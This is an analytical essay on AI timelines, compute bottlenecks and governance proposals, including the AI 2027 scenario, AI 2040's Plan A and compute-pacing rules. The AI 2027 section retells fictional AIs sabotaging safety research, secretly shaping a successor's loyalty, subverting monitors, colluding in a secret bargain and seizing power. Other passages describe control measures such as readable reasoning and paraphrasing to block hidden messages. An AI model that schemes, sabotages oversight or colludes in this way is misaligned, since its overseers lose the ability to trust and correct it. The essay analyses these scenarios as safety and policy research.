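Better algorithms also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. This may not help much if the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest models, since these don't need less compute as the largest models grow. But Forethought points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute over the past decade, so companies could run fewer of these large experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. That is a good argument against a strict bottleneck, but it doesn't show that researchers could do without more compute, because total compute was growing quickly throughout. Forethought puts the chance of a software explosion despite compute bottlenecks at only 10 to 40 percent, where an explosion means at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training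 compute within a year on fixed hardware.

In a paper also called *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity directly. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. When they counted research compute in operations, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means labour could easily replace compute. When they counted it by the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, the estimate was −0.10. This is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the lowest possible elasticity, at which labour cannot replace compute at all.

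The data are not sufficient to determine which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always spent a third as much on research compute as on training. Denain and Wu found that final training runs made up a small share of OpenAI's spending, which is hard to reconcile with that ratio unless "training" includes many runs that never led to a released model.

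Two papers from 2026 instead examine whether the feedback from AI research is already strong enough to sustain accelerating progress. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that each additional point must raise research productivity by at least 15 percent for progress to keep accelerating with fixed compute and human labour. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from its models, or about 9 percent for each of the 16 points the models had gained since February 2025. The fourfold figure is probably too high, but Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to be rising.

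The 15 percent threshold assumes that algorithms improve 3x a year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of 10x a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7 percent if everything else stayed the same. The reported gain is already above that. Tadepalli (2026) finds a similar sensitivity in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. A self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49 percent of his simulations, and uncertainty about how quickly algorithms become more efficient matters more than all his other inputs combined. His model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so the 49 percent figure doesn't address the compute-bottleneck objection.

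Evidence also suggests that AI researchers would need larger training runs to benefit from their discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, have improved 2.5x a year at the frontier but only 1.5x a year at small scale. If the best new methods work only in larger runs, a freeze on compute would limit progress even with unlimited AI labour. However, researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because companies kept paying for them, and they might find methods that don't need larger runs if compute stopped growing.

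This evidence suggests that proportionality is a reasonable approximation while AI still adds modestly to research, but a poor one once AI does most of it. A limit on compute growth would then have a slowdown factor below 2. The factor would not necessarily fall to 1, because the AIs doing the research also run on compute, so limiting a company's total compute would limit how many of them it could use.

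### Spending and horizons since the forecast

OpenAI's spending plans have changed several times. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of committing $1.4 trillion to 30 gigawatts of computing capacity. In February 2026 the company was targeting about $600 billion through 2030, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO* (2026). By July the projection was about $750 billion, as Mint's *OpenAI’s Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up* reported from a single unnamed source. An investor presentation that month put it at $856 billion, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

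These totals are not directly comparable with the projection Whitfill and colleagues used, but that projection was probably too low. Fortune (2025) noted in November that OpenAI's published financial figures predated its latest computing deals.

The 43 percent increase in the total, from $600 billion to $856 billion, does not necessarily mean faster growth. If OpenAI spent 43 percent more every year, its compute would jump once and then grow at the same rate as before. The horizon and OpenAI's compute have grown at nearly the same rate, so the jump would add about half a doubling to the horizon, or less than four months of progress at the old pace. The delays would shrink more if most of the extra money came after 2028, when compute growth slows in the earlier projection. The totals also include compute for serving customers, which is not part of the model.

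Time horizons have moved further from the forecast. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, both 2025 Anthropic models, and a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. In March, METR lowered its recent estimates by up to 20 percent. Tadepalli gives a range of four to seven months per doubling. In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

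At seven months per doubling, the horizon grows about 3.3x a year, roughly as fast as the world's stock of AI chips has been growing. At four months per doubling, it grows 8x a year. Either the leading companies' R&D compute grew far faster than the supply of chips, or the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth has risen from about 1 to about 1.7. Better training methods and AI's own contribution to research could each have raised that ratio. Cunningham and colleagues note that, according to OpenAI in July 2026, the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The second equation has no term for that kind of labour.

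Faster growth would also remove most of the predicted four-year delay for month-long tasks at 50 percent reliability. Going from 16-hour tasks to month-long tasks (167 hours) takes about 3.4 doublings. Counting from spring 2026, that would take until about mid-2027 at four months per doubling, or early 2028 at seven. Both dates fall before or near the point when OpenAI's compute growth slows in the 2025 projection. Tasks that are longer or need higher reliability could still be delayed.

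The higher reliability levels may matter more in practice. METR (2026) cautions that people can't necessarily hand over every task shorter than an AI's 50 percent horizon, because some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98 percent of the time. The human times behind the horizons are also uncertain, and averaging them differently would raise the estimated task lengths by about 25 percent. That is a third of a doubling, too little to explain the faster growth.

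## AI 2027: one story with two endings

*AI 2027* is a story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company that automates its own AI research and builds superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025. The story splits in October 2027, when a committee decides whether OpenBrain should slow down. In the race ending, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and AIs that only pretend to share human goals take over and eventually kill nearly everyone. In the slowdown ending, superintelligence arrives in April 2028, and people stay in charge of it.

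Humanity survives in the ending with a four-month delay, but most of the difference between the endings comes from an assumption that OpenBrain's safety research succeeds during those months.

### How the authors wrote it

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then asked what would happen next, and repeated this until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on past trends, comments from more than 100 people, and about 25 tabletop exercises in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments. Until the end of 2026, the story mostly extends existing trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. In 2027, AIs begin to speed up AI research, and the authors think progress that year could plausibly be about five times slower or faster than they depict.

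The AI 2027 team wrote the race ending first and says it wasn't aiming for any particular outcome. It added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful course from roughly the same premises. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in *Footnotes* that the slowdown ending was harder to write because this time the team was trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point.

The race ending is a guess at what would happen if OpenBrain carried on, while the slowdown ending takes it as given that people kept control and describes how they would most likely have done so. Because the authors chose that outcome in advance, the slowdown ending can't show how often a slowdown would turn out well.

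### From chip production to training runs

Dean's compute supplement provides the quantities behind the story, in three steps.

The first is chip production. Dean assumes that chips of a given size become 1.35x more powerful each year and that manufacturers produce 1.65x more chip area, which together give growth of about 2.2x. High-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that connects it to the processors limit production through 2027. Silicon wafers don't, since AI chips used at most 3 percent of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the main manufacturer, in 2023. Dean expects memory and packaging capacity to double every year, but divides that growth by 1.2 because each generation of chips is harder to make. In his forecast, the world's stock of AI chips grows from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. After that, he expects wafer supply to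 slow the growth in chip production to about 1.25x a year.

Next, Dean divides the stock among companies. He treats OpenAI as the leader for illustration and raises its share from 5 percent at the end of 2024 to 20 percent at the end of 2027. Over the same period, Anthropic goes from 4 to 11 percent, xAI from 2 to 12, and China's frontier developers from 2 to 12. The share held by smaller users shrinks, and Google and Meta move chips from other work into frontier AI. The world's compute grows tenfold and the leading company's share grows about fourfold, so that company ends up with 40 times as much compute as it had.

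The last step is how that company uses its compute.

| Use | Share in 2024 | Share in late 2027, race ending |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 20% |
| Generating synthetic training data | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 13% |
| Monitoring AIs | 2% | 4% |

The size of a training run follows from the three steps. While OpenBrain trains its model Agent-1, from July 2025 to February 2026, the world has about 18 million H100-equivalents. OpenBrain has 9 percent of them and uses 40 percent of its share, or about 650,000 H100-equivalents, for training. At 30 percent efficiency, these perform 4 × 10^27 FLOP in eight months, which is Dean's figure for Agent-1. Agent-2, which finishes training in March 2027, uses 2 × 10^28 FLOP, a thousand times as much as GPT-4 did. Agent-3 and Agent-4 each add about 10^28 FLOP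 of further training.

Dean considers his estimates of compute production and distribution informed but uncertain, and his breakdown of how the company uses its compute only a best guess. The breakdown for 2024 already looks doubtful, because training runs take about 60 percent of the compute left after customers and monitoring, far more than Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI's final runs. Even allowing for runs that never led to a released model, Dean probably gave experiments too small a share. That share matters later in the story because experiments limit OpenBrain's progress once AIs do the research.

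### The vote in October 2027

In March 2027, Agent-3 becomes a superhuman coder, an AI that does the work of the best human programmer faster and more cheaply. Algorithmic progress speeds up fourfold. By then China has stolen Agent-2, and by the summer the leading Chinese developer, DeepCent, is about two months behind OpenBrain. In September, OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

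Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its developers tried to give it. It works on designing its successor and plans to make that successor loyal to Agent-4. Researchers become suspicious, though their evidence is inconclusive. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research, as though the noise had disrupted deliberate sabotage. Other tools suggest that Agent-4 is thinking about deception and AI takeover when its work gives it no reason to.

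A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the press. In response, the US government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The committee must decide whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4, and the two endings differ from this point on.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | OpenBrain continues with Agent-4 | The committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and OpenBrain later shuts Agent-4 down |
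| OpenBrain's share of world compute | About 20% | Rises from 20% to 50% |
| Safety work | Fixes and monitoring, which the AIs subvert | More outside experts, and new models that reason in readable English |
| Does alignment succeed? | No | Yes, with the second new model |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Lead over DeepCent | Grows to three months | Disappears by December 2027, then returns |
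| Who ends up in control | The AIs | The Oversight Committee, at least at first |

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain gets its extra compute from its American competitors. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to close the frontier projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and sell OpenBrain most of their chips. Chinese officials want a mutual slowdown, but the two governments never agree to one. They reach their first agreement in July 2028, after both sides have superhuman AIs, and those AIs negotiate it. *AI 2040*, a later recommendation by the same authors, calls for a slowdown agreement between all the major powers, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

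### How much the delay explains

Superintelligence arrives two months after the vote in one ending and six months after it in the other. That is a slowdown factor of 3 measured from the vote, but only about 1.1 measured from the story's publication. The delay would probably be longer without the extra chips, because OpenBrain is constrained mainly by compute for experiments. American cyberattacks also slow DeepCent, by 25 percent in December 2027 and 40 percent in February 2028. The comparison therefore combines a slowdown at OpenBrain with a 2.5-fold increase in its share of compute, the closure of its domestic rivals and the sabotage of DeepCent.

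OpenBrain uses the time to replace Agent-4. Its first new model, Safer-1, starts from the initial training of Agent-2 but has to reason in written English instead of the internal number sequences that Agent-4 used. Kokotajlo and Lifland add that OpenBrain paraphrases the model's thoughts to make it difficult to hide messages in them. Safer-1 speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, but researchers can read what it is planning. They try many training methods, check each result by reading the model's thoughts, and have an aligned model, Safer-2, by January 2028. Safer-2 helps oversee Safer-3, which designs the superintelligent Safer-4.

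The slowdown ending depends on several uncertain steps. Someone has to discover Agent-4's scheming, though AI 2027 considers it very plausible that nobody would notice. Researchers then have about three months to find a training method that gives AIs the right goals, and the method must keep working for AIs whose reasoning people can't follow. By April 2028, AIs have written most of the tests and most of the argument that Safer-4 is safe, and some of OpenBrain's own researchers beg for more time. The outcome is good because AI 2027 assumes that Safer-4 is aligned.

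If the new training method in the slowdown ending had only appeared to work, and everything else had happened the same way, OpenBrain would have built a misaligned superintelligence in April 2028. The result would probably have resembled the race ending with a four-month delay. People could have kept control without slowing down if Agent-4 had been aligned from the start, and Kokotajlo and Lifland believe that most frontier companies are aiming for something like this.

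AI 2027 contains neither of these versions, but its slowdown ending includes something close to the first. DeepCent also suspects that its AI is misaligned, can't risk falling further behind, and picks a safety method that takes little time. The method fails, and the resulting AI betrays China in a secret bargain with Safer-4.

Compute also matters most in that bargain. Safer-4 gets the better terms because it and its American partners are more powerful, and OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's compute. In the story, compute decides which side wins, but whether the winner's AI serves people depends on alignment. The delay helps only by giving the researchers a chance to solve alignment, and the story gives no probability that four months would be enough.

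Kokotajlo and colleagues say the slowdown ending makes "optimistic technical alignment assumptions" and isn't a recommendation, although they do think slowing down is the better choice at the scenario's vote. They describe the ending as muddling through with luck, hard work and decent people winning power struggles.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes another assumption by giving OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each only a month behind at the start of 2027, because no company was clearly ahead in early 2026. If OpenBrain alone spent three months rebuilding its model, both would overtake it. A slowdown like the one in *AI 2027* would therefore depend even more on the government stopping the other companies.

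### The timelines model and its critics

The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for transformative AI to arrive, but their medians were later. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. A forecast's median can fall after its most likely year when the forecast has a long tail of late dates. Many readers took the title as a prediction that transformative AI would arrive in 2027.

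The blogger titotal published the best-known criticism of the timelines model in June 2025. One version of the model assumed that each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years whether AI can currently handle tasks of an hour or a second. The forecast therefore barely depends on how capable AI is today, a serious flaw in a model meant to extrapolate from measured capability. The blogger also objected that a curve the forecasters had published didn't match their model.

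Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model but defended accelerating growth. He argued that an AI able to do any task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, so the trend must steepen at some point for such an AI to exist. This is a fair argument for some acceleration, but it doesn't show that acceleration had begun by 2025 or that 10 percent per doubling is the right rate.

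In July 2025 the authors pushed their median back by 1.5 years, more than four times the delay between the two endings. In December they corrected the graph, and they later replaced the model with the AI Futures Model. In early 2026 new data led them to move their estimates earlier. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

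A separate takeoff model covers the nine months from the superhuman coder to superintelligence. For each step, AI 2027 estimates how long it would take with only humans improving the software, then shortens the estimate to allow for help from AI. Critics doubt that AI labour could speed up research so much without more compute, and Epoch AI and Forethought disagree on the same point. The model does include a large bottleneck. In September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at 50 times human speed, but algorithmic progress is only about 50 times faster. If the bottleneck were tighter, the takeoff would take longer and a two-month lead would matter less, so the committee would have less reason to fear a pause.

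### Grading the story against events

The AI 2027 team estimated that progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 percent of the pace the scenario predicted, and by July 2026 they put it at "more like 75%". In the story, the superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. At 65 percent of that pace throughout, it would arrive around March 2028, and at 75 percent, in late 2027. This calculation is crude because progress in the story accelerates in 2027 and a small shortfall in AI's help with research could grow.

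AI 2027 was graded by the people who wrote it, but some of its numbers can be checked against other estimates. Dean's figures imply that the leading company had about 1.6 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's later estimate for OpenAI was 1.7 million. The projected training runs have been less accurate. In the scenario, Agent-1 finishes training by February 2026 with about eight times the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, which is still the largest known run. As with Epoch AI's investment paths, the hardware forecast seems to have been better than the forecast of how companies would use the hardware.

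All of this evidence concerns the story before the endings split, mostly the part that Kokotajlo and colleagues based on existing trends. The vote is still a year away. Progress at exactly the predicted pace would make the shared story more credible, but it wouldn't show whether Agent-4's successor could be trained to have the right goals. Slower progress would postpone the vote and perhaps give researchers more time before it, without showing which ending would follow.

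## AI 2040: a treaty path against a race path

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China agree by treaty to slow AI development, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The AI Futures Project published it in July 2026 as a recommendation. The treaty gives researchers about a decade to solve alignment, compared with about three months in *AI 2027*.

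The treaty slows the growth of AI capabilities but not AI's spread through the economy. By 2037 in the scenario, AIs and robots do most of the work and only 8 percent of Americans have jobs. Compute also grows faster than it does today, which leads to the most serious objection to the plan.

### The choice in 2029

In the story, 2027 and 2028 resemble 2026, but with richer companies and more capable agents. AI becomes the main issue of the 2028 presidential election. The new president has five options, which Kokotajlo described in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in late July 2026.

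| Plan | What the US government does |
|---|---|
| D ("do nothing") | Lets companies race to automate AI research and hand more decisions to AIs |
| C | Regulates, but only as far as America's lead of a few months over China allows |
| B | Regulates in the same way and sabotages Chinese AI to protect the lead |
| A | Makes a deal with China that each side can verify, and continues slowly |
| S ("shut it all down") | Agrees with China that existing AIs may keep running but nobody may create new ones |

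Plan D is the reference path. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, which includes cyberattacks on DeepCent, was closest to Plan B. The AI Futures Project also wrote short scenarios for Plans B, C and D. In all three, the talks with China fail because the United States won't let China check US compliance.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, explains why China might accept a treaty. He says Chinese leaders share many of the American worries about AI, and because they are behind, an enforced tie would improve their position. The story assumes that America makes only good choices, so he doesn't need to explain why America would cooperate.

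Even on Kokotajlo's own forecast, the story's negotiations may start too late. His median date for full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, before a president elected that November would take office, so there is about an even chance that companies automate AI research before the negotiations begin. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, for example by limiting their research compute, and then invite China to do the same. Domestic regulation could start sooner, and he expects it to slow China too, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress.

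### Counting the chips

The two governments first take control of new chips. Only a few companies design or manufacture AI chips, so inspectors at the factories can ensure that chips go only to licensed buyers. The governments then trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centres that the other side may audit. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project expects to find 98.5 percent of existing chips this way. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. Kokotajlo's team estimates that the first installation would cost less than $10 billion and that the equipment would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

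*Total research transparency would be nice*, a commentary on the plan, describes the first agreement as a crude stopgap that the two countries later develop into a full regime. From about 2030, companies have to keep training separate from customer service. They keep the data centres that serve customers private but publish activity logs from those that train models, including the methods and the values that developers try to give their AIs. Each country regulates its own companies and can see whether the other applies the same rules.

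Both governments set the same ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. They try to improve capability mostly by adding compute, because a hidden project can copy an algorithm but not a guarded data centre. The additional compute also lets companies use safer but less efficient methods, such as having AIs reason in readable text.

The stock of compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and then between 1.3-fold and twofold a year until 2040, according to a supplement quoted in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Fivefold growth is faster than the recent rate of about 3.3-fold. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, this faster growth in compute would speed up algorithmic progress, so the treaty has to hold back discoveries that the hardware would otherwise make possible. To do that, inspectors need to know what companies run on their chips as well as how many they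 have.

Some chips would go unaccounted for. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, one of the plan's authors cites a colleague's median estimate that a competent secret project in China could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's compute. Even with the 1.5 percent that Alexander treats as missing, the AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve themselves at an accelerating rate. The same author still sees a risk of about 20 percent that a secret project will overtake the legal ones or be on course to do so. *Additional research for Plan A*, the team's list of open questions, acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about these estimates and notes that team members had different intuitions.

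### The hold and the handover

In the mid-2030s, AIs match top human experts in almost every profession, and governments halt further gains in capability. On the race path, AI would have reached this level in 2030. About half of the ten-year delay therefore comes from reaching that level more slowly, and the other half from staying there.

During the hold, safety depends mainly on control, meaning that the AIs can't do much harm even if they are misaligned. They work in guarded data centres with too little bandwidth to smuggle out a copy of a model, and AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. Researchers use these AIs to study alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that humans alone could solve alignment in a decade, but thinks that a billion honest AIs doing research at 100 times human speed might need only a few years.

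Around 2040, governments give AIs the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons, once researchers are confident that the AIs are aligned. Human leaders continue to make ordinary policy. *Plan A by AI 2040*, an independent review, observes that the scenario seems to deliberately avoid calling this handover wise.

Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, but Alexander writes that this is only "for narrative flow". The AIs could take until 2100 if they needed to, and the hold could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. The ten-year delay is therefore partly a storytelling choice. Counting from publication, it gives a slowdown factor of about 3.5, but nobody calculated it from the treaty's terms.

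### Growth under a cap

An AI that can do any expert's job is like an additional worker, and Kokotajlo expects the number of such AIs to double once or twice a year, as fast as factories can make chips and robots. They are a small part of the economy at first, but once they outnumber people, the whole economy grows nearly as fast as their population.

80,000 Hours puts economic growth in the scenario at about 85 percent by 2032–33, while Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* gives 50 percent for 2032. The two figures may refer to successive years. Over the 2030s, world output grows about 200-fold, an average of 70 percent a year. The share of Americans with jobs falls from 62 percent in 2027 to 8 percent in 2036–37.

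Governments decide that such fast growth is destabilising and limit it to about one doubling a year through a cap-and-trade scheme for compute and robots. Under such a scheme, a government fixes the total and companies trade permits for shares of it. This limit on the number of AI workers and robots is separate from the ceiling on how capable an AI may be.

International coordination matters here because small differences in growth compound. Alexander calculates that if America's economy grew 150 percent a year and China's 100 percent, America's would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years. The governments therefore confine AI-driven industry to special zones that all of them can monitor.

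The scheme also funds a citizens' dividend, which grows from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. The dividend is a poor guide to how much richer people become, because it grows 64-fold in those two years while the cap allows output to grow only fourfold. Alexander says the amounts are adjusted for extreme deflation, which may explain much of the difference.

Windfall Trust reports that critics dispute how quickly AI spreads through the economy in the scenario. Slower adoption would leave more people in work but reduce the revenue meant to support those who lost their jobs. Kokotajlo expects the abundance to be popular and the social change to be "very bewildering and scary".

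### Testing a plan by writing it out

The AI Futures Project wrote the plan year by year, with more than a dozen supplements, because detail exposes requirements that a summary can leave out. For example, if countries slowed AI development but kept building data centres, and the treaty failed in 2035, they would resume the race with far more compute than they had before the deal. This risk led the team to add a fourth principle, that countries must be able to reverse the build-up. The original three were buying time, publishing research and spreading AI widely.

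Openness creates another conflict, since publishing research helps regulators and hidden projects alike. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* compares three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Progress that hidden projects could use | Safety-relevant information available to the public and governments |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publish all training code and algorithms | 38% | 90% |
| Isolated auditors release agreed findings | 24% | 40% |
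| Isolated auditors send almost nothing out | 7% | 0% |

These percentages are one author's guesses, but they make the trade-off clear enough to argue about. Publication also lets outsiders find gaps. One reader replied to the AI Futures Project's announcement that the options leave out a government takeover of the AI companies, which American law may allow and voters might like. The blog post *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* lists some of the plan's assumptions, including that dangerous AI will still need large data centres and that inspectors can detect hidden training runs.

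This kind of test can expose flaws in a detailed plan, but passing it doesn't show that the plan would work. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". It also assumes that the alignment research succeeds. To estimate how often the treaty would succeed, AI 2040 would have to let each uncertain step fail as often as its authors expect it to in reality.

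### The authors' odds

AI 2040 puts the chance that something like Plan A will happen at 5 to 20 percent. Even if it does, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent. Together, these estimates imply a 4 to 17 percent chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates a 95 percent chance of a "great future" if governments carry out the plan well for ten years. The estimate falls to 50 percent with a simple cap on compute for the same period, and to 20 percent without a slowdown. On these estimates, how governments use the time seems to matter as much as how much time they gain.

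The 95 percent chance of a great future assumes the plan goes well, but a colleague estimates a 50 percent chance that an international slowdown would collapse or seriously degrade within ten years. If such a failure left the world no better off than having no slowdown, the chance of a great future would fall to about 58 percent, and the plan's advantage over racing would fall from 75 percentage points to about 38. If a failed treaty left the world worse off, the advantage would be even smaller.

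### If the treaty fails

Forethought argues that an intelligence explosion delayed by the treaty could be much worse, because more compute would make it faster. It calculates that compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year without the treaty would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

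The plan calls for "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where the rival can easily attack them. The chips also stop working unless the rival keeps sending encrypted signals. If either side breaks the deal, both lose the new compute and go back to reserves that match their previous compute.

Forethought doubts that a government could detect cheating and respond within days, or that it would choose to. If America cheated, China could destroy the American data centres only by accepting the loss of its own. To stop America from rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy. China would also go from having more than half as much compute as America to having a tenth as much. It might reasonably decide to race instead.

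Forethought suggests that countries stop adding hardware and improve software slowly. This would make algorithms more likely to leak to hidden projects, and developers might have to rely on AIs whose reasoning people can't read. But if this approach proved unsafe, governments could still add data centres, which is much easier than persuading anyone to demolish them. That is a strong reason to begin with software. Forethought supports the plan's basic logic but leans towards the software approach.

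### A fuller halt, a stall and the cost of waiting

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of superintelligence, favours something closer to Plan S. A full halt would keep the world from reaching expert-level AI, which governments under Plan A would have to contain for about five years. The main objection is that treaties don't last. Alexander cites New START, which Russia and the United States let expire in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years. If an agreement has a 50 percent chance of surviving each decade, a halt has an 18 percent chance of lasting 25 years.

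That reply is weaker than it looks, because a failed halt would leave less compute for a race than a failed Plan A, especially if governments had also dismantled the chip factories. But a hidden project would gain more from a halt, since no legal project would be ahead of it. The choice between a halt and Plan A depends largely on whether alignment research needs help from more capable AIs. If it does, a halt would use up political support during years in which researchers make little progress.

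Even without a treaty, AI's self-improvement may stall, and the race path would then not reach superintelligence in 2030. Forethought considers a software explosion on fixed hardware less likely than not. If a shortage of compute is what prevents an explosion, Plan A could create the danger it is meant to prevent by building up compute. Kokotajlo replies that people have predicted for years that deep learning would hit a wall, and have been wrong each time. That supports short timelines in general, but it doesn't show that research could accelerate on fixed hardware. A government could reduce the risk of acting needlessly by preparing inspections early and limiting research only after clear signs of acceleration.

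Waiting also has drawbacks. Alexander writes that if AI brings only a few useful inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong and the plan hardly matters either way. A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that a slowdown would then delay those inventions for no reason. Another reader answered that even without an AI takeover, AI could still concentrate power or gradually disempower people. If AI is as transformative as he expects, Alexander argues, even the slow path is faster than most optimists imagine, with a cure for cancer by 2035. This argument depends on the scenario's growth figures, and it compares the plan with other people's expectations instead of with a race that ends well. Such a race would bring expert-level AI about five years earlier, so some people would die under the plan who could have lived. Someone who thinks racing has a 20 percent chance of a great future may accept that delay.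 For someone who puts the chance at 90 percent, even a perfectly executed Plan A adds only five percentage points, and the risk of a failed treaty could easily cancel that gain.

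## Limits on research compute: the pacing proposals of 2026

Plan A needs China's agreement, but a government could also slow AI on its own by limiting how much compute its companies use for research. In the summer of 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which means deliberately moderating when companies develop AI above a given capability level. About a week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out rules that the United States could adopt without waiting for other countries.

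The AI Futures Project simulated two of these rules and compared each run with one that had no rule. In a separate 2026 calculation, based on a modified version of the same simulation, a company with a tenth of its R&D compute would progress about six times more slowly. In November 2026, Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* proposed a 15 percent cap on the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean expect the cap to gain about a year, which they think is most likely not enough.

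### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the successor to the models behind *AI 2027*, starts from a leading company's compute and human labour. Effective compute determines how capable the company's AIs are. More capable AIs write code faster and are better at choosing experiments and learning from them ("research taste"). This speeds up the company's research, which makes its software more efficient and raises effective compute again.

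As in Whitfill and colleagues' model, the growing difficulty of finding ideas and a shortage of compute for experiments slow this loop, and faster coding helps less and less once compute is the bottleneck. If research taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the difficulty of finding ideas, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before. In some simulations, AI goes from replacing human researchers to superintelligence within months. In others, progress stalls until the company gets more compute.

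The first milestone is Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Next comes the Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes the human researchers obsolete as well. The takeoff period ends with AI that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence comes after that.

Lifland and Kokotajlo each run the model with their own parameters and then adjust the results by judgement. In December 2025, Lifland moved his median from late 2030, the model's result, to mid-2032, mainly because he expected the model to contain mistakes. He also raised the chance that superintelligence would follow Automated Coder in under three years from 43 to 60 percent, because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy. Only some of the parameter values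 are based on data, and the AI Futures Project calls the others intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on the speed of takeoff than on dates, which matters here because the proposed rules act mostly during takeoff.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This was partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much that he lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80 percent reliability, from three years to one. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model for having 33 parameters, compared with 8 in the simpler model. It notes that changing just one of them, which determines whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, can move Automated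 Coder from 2028 to 2049.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that people disagree strongly about how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. They added two other ways to estimate it, one based on revenue and the other on how much AI already speeds up software engineers. Their forecast dates became only slightly earlier.

### The rules of August 2026

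The AI Futures Project's simplest option is a temporary pause, which a government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. The project regards the pause as a stopgap until one of two more sustainable rules is ready.

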